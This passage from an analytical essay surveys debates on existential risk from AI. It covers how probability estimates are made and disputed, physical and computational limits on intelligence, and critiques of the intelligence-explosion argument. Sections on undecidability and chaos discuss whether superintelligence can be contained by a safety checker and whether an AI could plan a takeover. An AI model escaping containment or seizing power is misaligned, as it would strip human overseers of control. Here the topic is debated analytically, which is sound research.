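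The estimated risk also depends on how uncertain estimates are combined. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a prize competition, argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he finds it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. To take a simpler example, if the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is about 1.4%. The smaller number may better describe a typical estimate. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the ordinary average, because on these assumptions there is an even chance that the risk is 20%.

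### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations take for granted that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens when it might not be. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the supporting argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in only two ways: with a sound argument or with an unsound one. These exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

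P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

Applying the conjunction rule to each part gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

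One in a thousand is a low estimate of the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study estimating that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals give the wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though such mistakes can kill. Physicists also make mistakes in dangerous experiments. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

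Particle colliders were the main test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis depended on about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were above about one in 1.5 million, the possibility of a mistake would add more to the risk than the calculated figure.

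The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only exist on planets that have survived, so we would find Earth intact even if most planets had been destroyed. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year. The episode is evidence that experts miss serious errors, as Ord and colleagues argue, but it also shows that a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion.

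The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create black holes. Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. If the machine could kill 6.5 billion people, and society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, the total risk must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 such safety arguments had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

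This is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. A physicist could reply that a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a mechanism for destroying the Earth, so 0.15% is far too high. The safety report also gave three arguments. The first was that black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, which would let matter stop those made by cosmic rays. The third was that if they could be both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The report's three arguments are not fully independent, since they all use current physics, but together they are much more convincing than any one alone.

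Ord and colleagues' argument is stronger for extremely small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the report, spoke of a probability below 10^−40. The physics may imply that figure if it is right, but nobody has reason to be so sure that it is right. If the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were only one in a million, the resulting probability of disaster would be one in 10 billion, which is 10^30 times larger than Mangano's figure.

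The same formula applies to speculative scenarios, with different results. Carlsmith's 5% estimate would hardly change if there were only a one in a thousand chance that his reasoning was unsound. For an argument about machines that nobody had built, that chance is surely much higher. If it is one half, and the risk would be 1% if the argument fails, the total falls to 3%. If the risk would instead be 20%, because the argument has overlooked other dangers, the total rises to 12.5%. Doubts about a moderate estimate can raise or lower it, so they are not a reason to treat the risk as zero.

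The same correction applies to claims of impossibility. A critic might argue that some limit on computation rules out superintelligence, so that P(X|A) is zero. If we are 90% sure the argument is sound, and would put the chance of superintelligence at 30% if it is unsound, our overall estimate should be 3%.

### How researchers arrive at their numbers

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They sorted the methods behind these claims into ten groups and rated each for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness, and accessibility, meaning how easily a small research group could apply it. Every method scored low or worse on at least one of the four criteria.

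About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. The reviewers thought this unsurprising, given the lack of data, and noted that many sciences use expert opinion successfully, but they objected to how people in this field used it. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few of those who published estimates reported having had such training.

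Estimates based on models and data can also disagree. Two groups of researchers estimated the risk that experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous would start a global pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million because they made different assumptions about the inputs.

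Beard and colleagues favour more structured ways of consulting experts. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. This makes people explain outlying views and exposes them to evidence they had missed, but it cannot supply evidence that none of them has. Beard and colleagues also warn that group discussion may make people conform or push them towards the extremes.

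In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum (2020), who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that the review had treated probability too separately from severity. The chance of a nuclear war differs from the chance of a nuclear war bad enough to end civilisation. If there were a 10% chance of nuclear war this century, and one in twenty nuclear wars led to collapse, the existential risk would be 0.5%. Most of the studies in the review had estimated only the first kind of probability. Baum also noted that the methods that scored best for quality scored worst for accessibility, and concluded that there are no shortcuts to good risk analysis. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that this trade-off exists but thought the field could easily do better on both counts.

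Baum argues that people don't always need a probability to decide whether to act on a danger. If a measure reduces the danger and has no drawbacks, a government should adopt it whether the danger is large or small. Probabilities matter when prevention is expensive or takes resources from something else.

### Are the numbers good enough for governments?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI. The first is to count similar past cases, but nothing in the past resembles human extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by counting thousands of small impacts and using physics to extrapolate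 to large ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is to trust the forecaster's judgement, but in a large forecasting tournament the judgements of well-informed people differed by a factor of at least a hundred.

They also doubt that a good track record would help. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the events range evenly from impossible to certain, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show from their scores which is better, even under a scoring rule that punishes overconfidence severely. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing.

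The example depends on averaging the rare events with all the others. An evaluator could instead look only at the events that the forecaster called 1% likely. If the true chance of each was one in a million, probably none of 300 such events would happen. If it was 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance that none happened. A few hundred suitable events are therefore enough to detect exaggeration of this size. This reply does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that someone who is good at forecasting rare bank failures or floods may have no skill at forecasting extinction.

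Their case also rests on legitimacy. Governments should be able to explain why they restrict people's freedom, and "an expert's intuition says 10%" is a poor explanation. They suspect that vague fears become precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated the chance of AI doom at 15% and considered this optimistic.

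Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus and so has an interest in the question, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman maintains that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful for policy, because stating them lets others track who is consistently right about AI progress, and because they can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. This is a good argument for publishing forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It is less helpful for forecasts of extinction, since nobody could check them after an extinction. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, the host accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief that people revise as evidence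 arrives. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only that these particular probabilities have too little evidence behind them.

A reader's comment under the essay raises a more serious difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. The reader asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader replies that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

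Governments that decline to estimate these probabilities are still making a choice about the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and not acting on their warning was also a choice. But they had damaged seals from earlier flights to examine, which are better evidence than a scenario.

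A government may not need a precise figure, though. Suppose that a measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by a tenth, and that the government would accept the measure's cost to save 100,000 lives. The measure is then worth adopting if the risk is above one in 8,000. Officials have to decide only whether the risk is above that threshold, and they can give reasons for their answer without claiming to know whether the risk is 2% or 5%. Published estimates for AI fall on both sides of the threshold, so the question remains open, but it is much easier to argue about in public than a precise figure.

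### Do vast stakes make up for weak numbers?

Some writers answer that the exact probability matters little because so much is at stake. An expected-value calculation multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 80 million deaths, more than enough to justify great expense. Rebecca Roache's defence of speculation relied on similar reasoning.

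Including future generations makes the result much stranger. With Bostrom's figure of 10^38 simulated beings per century, a one in 10^30 chance of saving a single century's worth of them counts as 100 million lives, which outweighs the certain rescue of 80 million people alive today. Nobody can tell a probability of 10^−30 from one of 10^−40, and anyone can invent a threat that is at least that likely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a vast number of people. You don't believe him, but if you multiply a tiny probability by a large enough number of victims, you have to hand over the wallet, and he can always name a larger number if you still doubt him.

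*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If those probabilities are roughly right, the reply works, and concern for people alive today is enough to justify action. But the critics dispute those probabilities, so anyone who uses this reply has to defend a figure such as 5% or 10% and can no longer say that the stakes make the number unimportant.

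Ord and colleagues' formula seems to forbid every action, because no one can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for the pencil but is weaker against an inventive writer, who can supply a mechanism for almost anything, and a detailed mechanism makes an improbable story feel likely.

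The cancelling argument can also be applied to precautions, however. Anyone who counts a one in a billion chance that a technology ends civilisation must also count the chance that banning it does so, perhaps by creating a government too powerful to remove or by delaying a defence against another threat. When the probabilities are that small, we usually cannot tell which is larger, so we cannot use the calculation to decide whether to ban the technology.

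Vast stakes also cannot help us choose between threats of extinction. If rogue AI, an engineered virus and self-replicating nanorobots would each kill everyone, the loss is the same in all three cases. The choice then depends on how likely each threat is, how much a given amount of money would reduce it, and what that money could do elsewhere. If a billion dollars would halve any one of these risks, spending it on a one in a thousand danger does a thousand times more good than spending it on a one in a million danger.

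## Do the limits of physics and computation rule these futures out?

Critics such as Milton Mueller appeal to hard limits on computation. Physics sets a minimum on the energy a computer needs to erase information, and a maximum on how fast a given mass can compute and how much information fits into a region of space. Computation also has mathematical limits, since some problems can't be solved by any computer and others would take far too long.

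### Energy, speed and memory

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. This minimum exists because the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so the trace of its old value has to go somewhere else. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, the surroundings warm up. Recent experiments have confirmed the bound, according to *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022).

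Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which a computer can in principle avoid. Flipping a bit, for example, loses no information, since a second flip restores it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could perform any calculation using only steps that can be undone. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes this approach, called reversible computing, as the only way around the limit. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones, but any real machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

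The limit on speed comes from the Berkeley mathematician Hans Bremermann. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, Bremermann (1962) conjectured that all systems, "manmade as well as biological", have a maximum data processing rate of 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of mass. Textbooks now usually give the limit as mc²/h, where m is the mass, c the speed of light and h Planck's constant. This comes to about 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second per gram.

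Other physicists criticised Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle, but a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin led to a similar figure. They proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is h divided by 2π. A computer with that energy can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 2 × 10^31 bits.

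Nobody is likely to build the ultimate laptop. Its memory would be hotter than 500 million degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also describes a less extreme version, in which each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit, that could perform about 10^40 operations per second. He ends the *Nature* version of his paper by estimating that computers would need 250 years to catch up with the ultimate laptop if they kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, which he thought highly unlikely (quoted in a mailing-list post by Clark, 2000).

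Even Lloyd's figure may not be a strict maximum. In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan argued that energy alone does not limit a computer's speed, and that to derive a speed limit one must also assume limits on how densely the computer stores information and how fast signals travel.

Jacob Bekenstein found the limit on information by thinking about black holes. Imagine lowering a package into one. The package's entropy, which measures how many bits it would take to specify the exact arrangement of its parts, disappears from view. Total entropy must not fall, so the black hole's own entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, has to grow by at least as much. Physicists can calculate the smallest possible growth, and this gives the most information that a package of energy E and radius R can hold:

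I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2).

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information an object can hold. For an object at rest, the limit is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits times its mass in kilograms and its radius in metres, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Jacob Bekenstein (1947-2015)*. A human brain, with a mass of 1.4 kilograms and a radius of about 7 centimetres, could hold at most 2.5 × 10^42 bits. "It's a very big bound, but it's a finite bound," Bekenstein told Marianne Freiberger (2014) in *The limits of information*. In his own *The Limits of Information*, Bekenstein put the bound for a cube one centimetre wide 18 orders of magnitude above any storage capacity he could foresee. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested the bound on a model of communication and found that it limits ordinary bits and quantum bits, but not always zero-bits, a weaker quantum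 resource.

Freiberger concludes that if a finite amount of information describes a brain completely, a computer could in theory recreate it, which is hopeful for people who want to upload their minds. But Aaronson points out that the number of bits needed to write down an object's full quantum state grows exponentially with the number of bits the object can store. A complete description of a brain at that level would not fit into any ordinary computer. An upload would need far less detail if thought depends only on neurons and their connections, but whether it does is a question for biologists that Bekenstein's bound does not help answer.

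### Chips and brains against Landauer's bound

The H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, used 700 watts to perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits. For 16-bit numbers, that is 16 to 64 bits, so the chip used roughly 4 to 15 million times the Landauer minimum.

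Conventional chips cannot close all of that gap. A transistor operating at the minimum would be unreliable, and much of a chip's energy goes into charging the wires between transistors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) account for both problems and estimate a ceiling of about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. They also report that efficiency has been doubling every 2.7 years. If this continued, chips would reach the ceiling in the mid-2040s. The ceiling applies to only one way of building chips, and reversible designs could in principle exceed it.

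Comparing the brain with these figures is harder because researchers disagree on what counts as an operation. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts nerve impulses. It estimates that each one uses 7.8 billion times the Landauer minimum and that the whole cortex has 3.7 watts available for them, enough for about 1.6 × 10^11 impulses per second. Takahashi instead assumes 10^16 calculations per second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates up to 6.2 × 10^18 high-precision operations per second. If each of these erases 128 bits, the brain's computing uses 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. Published estimates therefore place the brain's energy use between close to the Landauer minimum and nearly eight billion times it.

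The physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer equal to a human brain would need 10 terawatts, about half the power humanity uses. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg (2016) worked backwards from this estimate to about 4 × 10^20 operations per second. On Krauss's figures, a 100-watt graphics chip would equal one hundred-billionth of a brain, yet such chips could already transcribe speech fairly well. Sandberg objected that if you assume a number of operations for the brain and calculate an energy requirement from it, you can get "any answer you want".

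The table shows how far the answers differ, assuming 16-bit operations that each erase 64 bits. A real brain runs on 15 to 20 watts.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Power needed with H100 chips | Landauer minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation per nerve impulse in the cortex | 1.6 × 10^11 | 0.1 watts | 0.00000003 watts |
| Takahashi | 10^16 | 7 kilowatts | 0.002 watts |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 6.2 × 10^18 | 4.4 megawatts | 1 watt |
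| Krauss, as Sandberg reconstructs him | 4 × 10^20 | 280 megawatts | 70 watts |

On these assumptions, Krauss's figure cannot describe a real brain, because a brain that matched it would break Landauer's limit. The other three estimates are compatible with physics but differ by a factor of 40 million. None of them shows how to write software as capable as a brain.

A machine could outperform the brain by using more energy, even if it could do little better per joule. The 2025 estimate, which a critic might prefer, implies that the brain already computes almost as efficiently as physics allows for any machine that erases information. Even on that estimate, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts and operating at Ho and colleagues' ceiling could perform about 300 times as many high-precision operations per second as the brain. The other estimates leave machines even more room to outperform it.

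### What the physical limits exclude

Physical limits rule out a singularity in which intelligence literally becomes infinite, because a machine of finite size and energy cannot store infinite information or think infinitely fast. But the singularity hypothesis in its usual form is only that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and no limit described here rules that out. Lloyd's computer made of ordinary matter is at least 19 orders of magnitude faster than a brain on any estimate in the table.

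Some critics say that fundamental limits on computation would prevent self-improvement. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replies in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy 2021) that the limits don't matter if they lie above human capabilities. He is right about the physical limits, but his reply is incomplete, because it also matters how far above us a limit lies. A machine that could never be more than 5% better than the best human scientists would be much less frightening. The distance is enormous for energy, speed and memory. David Thorstad's argument from physical constraints on growth addresses the separate question of whether anyone can cover much of that distance.

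Eray Özkural, a fierce critic of AI doom scenarios, calls them scientifically implausible in *Godseed* (2014), but still expects people to build computers much faster than a human brain. He thinks this will take many decades, and that computers won't reach the physical limits of computation any time soon because nobody can create the extreme conditions required. He doubts there will be a singularity because experiments and manufacturing are slow.

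The rule against infinite computation may have an exception. Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, and in 1979 Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation in an ever-colder universe could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite store of energy by hibernating for longer and longer between them. The accelerating expansion of the universe, which astronomers discovered in 1998, probably prevents this by setting a lowest temperature. Even if it didn't, a mind that thinks more and more slowly would pose little threat.

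The limits also count against some arguments for alarm. Yampolskiy writes that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence matters a lot when multiplied by the "infinite value of the Universe". If value depends on the lives or thoughts of beings within our reach, and we can reach only finite matter and energy, that value is finite.

Transhumanists also use physical limits to calculate how many people could live in the future. Bostrom's figure of 10^38 simulated beings per century comes from assuming 10^13 stars, 10^42 operations per second from the energy of each, and 10^17 operations per second for each mind. In *Superintelligence*, he divided a star's output of around 10^26 watts by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, which gives roughly 10^47 operations per second. He concluded that the accessible universe could support at least 10^58 lives. It is therefore odd to accuse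 these writers of ignoring the limits of computation. A better criticism is that physical limits give only a maximum and don't show how likely our descendants are to get near it.

The speed of light mainly limits very large machines. As Takahashi points out, a mind cannot react as a whole faster than signals can cross it. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the width of the Earth, so even a planet-sized computer could in principle respond faster than a human brain, which takes about a tenth of a second. Light would take 17 minutes to cross a computer as wide as the Earth's orbit. A single mind that spans many stars and reacts quickly everywhere is impossible, but a dangerous machine could be far smaller. Heat similarly limits how fast self-replicating machines could spread.

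### Undecidable problems

A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this to show that nobody can write a perfect safety checker. Suppose a program, Harm, could always tell whether running a given program would harm people. Take any program T and build a new one that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T eventually stops, so checking it with Harm would reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

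The undecidability proof is sound, but it counts against the hope of guaranteed containment. It assumes that somebody has built a superintelligence, so it does not show that building one is impossible. Critics who cite it as a reason to dismiss the danger have the result backwards.

The proof also shows less about containment than the paper's title suggests. It works for any machine that can run arbitrary programs, including an idealised laptop, so it has little to do with superintelligence. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but engineers could use a more cautious one that blocks any program it cannot prove safe, although this would block many harmless programs too. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, works only for highly restricted programs, whereas we would want a superintelligence to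 work on problems such as epidemics and poverty, with the whole state of the world as its input. This is a serious practical objection, but it does not follow from the theorem, because engineers may still be able to prove a particular program safe if they design it for that purpose.

Particular cases can sometimes be solved even when no general method exists, as an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues has since shown. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size that do stop. No program can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 nobody knew the answer even for machines with only five internal states, because about 40 of them behaved too strangely for anyone to prove that they never stop. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024 an online group of volunteers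 settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

Undecidability does mean that a superintelligence could not predict the behaviour of every possible program, including every program it might write to replace itself. A story in which an AI foresees everything that any future system will do is therefore false. But people can't predict the behaviour of every program either. In 1950, Turing answered a similar objection by noting that although any particular machine has limits, nobody had proved that the human intellect has none.

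### Problems that take too long

Some problems are solvable, but would take a computer an absurd amount of time. If the only way to solve a problem with n yes-or-no choices is to try every combination, there are 2^n combinations, and each extra choice doubles the work. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, since 2^20 is about a million. Takahashi concludes that for many problems, more computing power brings only logarithmic gains. Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations since it began, which is too few to try every combination of 400 choices.

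Encryption is a practical example. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could try every 256-bit key in about two and a half minutes. With 512-bit keys, it would need around 5 × 10^71 years. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot break a well-designed code by trying every key, so a scenario that depends on this is wrong. But the AI might still find an unknown mathematical shortcut, exploit a bug in the software, or persuade an employee to hand over the key.

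These calculations assume that no method is better than trying every possibility. For many important problems, mathematicians have not proved this. And when they call a problem intractable, they usually mean that the hardest cases take too long to solve, and those cases may be unlike the ones people meet in practice. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, is a standard example of a hard problem, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points from the design of a computer chip. A delivery company can also do very well with a route that is 2% longer than the shortest one.

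Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without playing perfectly. No computer has worked out the best move in every position, and there are far too many positions to try them all. Intractability therefore refutes claims that a superintelligence would always find the best possible plan, or could design any machine simply by searching through all the options. But a machine could still plan better than we do, because we face the same problems with less computing power.

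### Systems that nobody can predict far ahead

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀, after time t it is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ measures how fast the error grows. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable maximum Δ, which happens at t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, better measurements buy surprisingly little time. If errors double every day, measuring the system a million times more accurately adds only 20 days to the forecast.

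Weather is even less predictable than this formula suggests. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. Meteorologists generally think nobody could forecast the daily weather more than about two weeks ahead, even with nearly perfect instruments. More intelligence would not help much, because it would not supply the missing information about the present state of the atmosphere.

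Some stories about superintelligence ignore the limits on prediction. A machine could not work out today which storm will strike a particular city in ten years. If human affairs are similarly sensitive to small accidents, as seems likely, it also could not plan a takeover as a fixed chain of hundreds of events, each depending on exactly how people responded to the last. Takahashi argues that, in a conflict between machines, an AI could be sure of staying ahead only if it could predict its rivals and its environment over a longer period than they need to respond. He thinks a slight advantage in forecasting would not be enough.

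But an agent that can watch what happens and adjust does not need a long forecast, just as a pilot can fly through turbulence without predicting every gust. Some outcomes hardly depend on the details. Epidemiologists can often tell that an outbreak will spread even when they cannot say who will infect whom. Luck can also matter as much as foresight. Takahashi allows that one AI might gain a temporary lead by accident and use it to make that lead permanent before the others catch up.

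## Can shortages of compute, energy and ideas stop AI from improving itself?

It is physically possible for machines to outperform the brain by a wide margin, but AI companies could run short of chips, electricity, data or good ideas long before they got near a physical limit. Such shortages matter most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine could go on improving itself for years with smaller and smaller gains. Self-improvement therefore need not lead to an "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s would be inevitable once a machine could design better machines than people can.

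### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit.

Bostrom then assumed that the system's own contribution to the design work grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by another unit. He based the second assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and on advances in software. If constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each additional unit of capacity must take less effort than the last. On these assumptions, according to *Against the singularity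 hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the system's intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity as month 18 ends.

A short calculation reproduces these figures. Let *I* equal 1 when the system contributes as much design effort as everybody else put together, and suppose that everybody else's effort stays constant. The time in months to reach intelligence *I* is then

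t = 18 × [1 − log₂(1 + 1/*I*)].

The next table keeps the same starting point and changes only the assumption about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 15 months | about 2,150 years |

In every row a machine improves itself, and the first doubling takes between seven and sixteen months. Only the top row shows an intelligence explosion, so the dispute is mostly about recalcitrance.

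### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then quickly grow by several orders of magnitude.

He first argues that growth this fast is rare and tends not to last, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

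Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and chipmakers kept Moore's law going by spending vastly more on it. He argues that using AI researchers would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the shrinking supply of easy ideas rather than from the researchers.

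Bottlenecks are his third reason. Suppose that engineers make a fraction *p* of a process *s* times faster and leave the rest alone. The whole process then runs

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times as fast. If they speed up nine-tenths of it a hundredfold, the whole becomes about nine times faster. Even if that nine-tenths took no time at all, the whole could only become ten times faster. To improve AI hardware, companies have to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

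He then turns to physical constraints on hardware. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Researchers who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he thinks few readers will believe.

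This argument depends on the scale used to measure progress. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a player whose rating rises steadily multiplies their odds of beating any fixed opponent. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and nobody has shown that either is the right scale for intelligence.

### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

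The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this single example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and cannot show what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

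Bostrom gave more detailed reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, train systems on much larger libraries, or run them on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this may happen but sees no reason to expect gains large and lasting enough for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that a system might become able to apply its general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad thinks these suggestions only restate the hypothesis.

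Thorstad's last objection is that Bostrom misread Moore's law. Chipmakers had to increase their effort to keep doubling capacity, and each doubling eventually took eighteen times as much effort as it had at first. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

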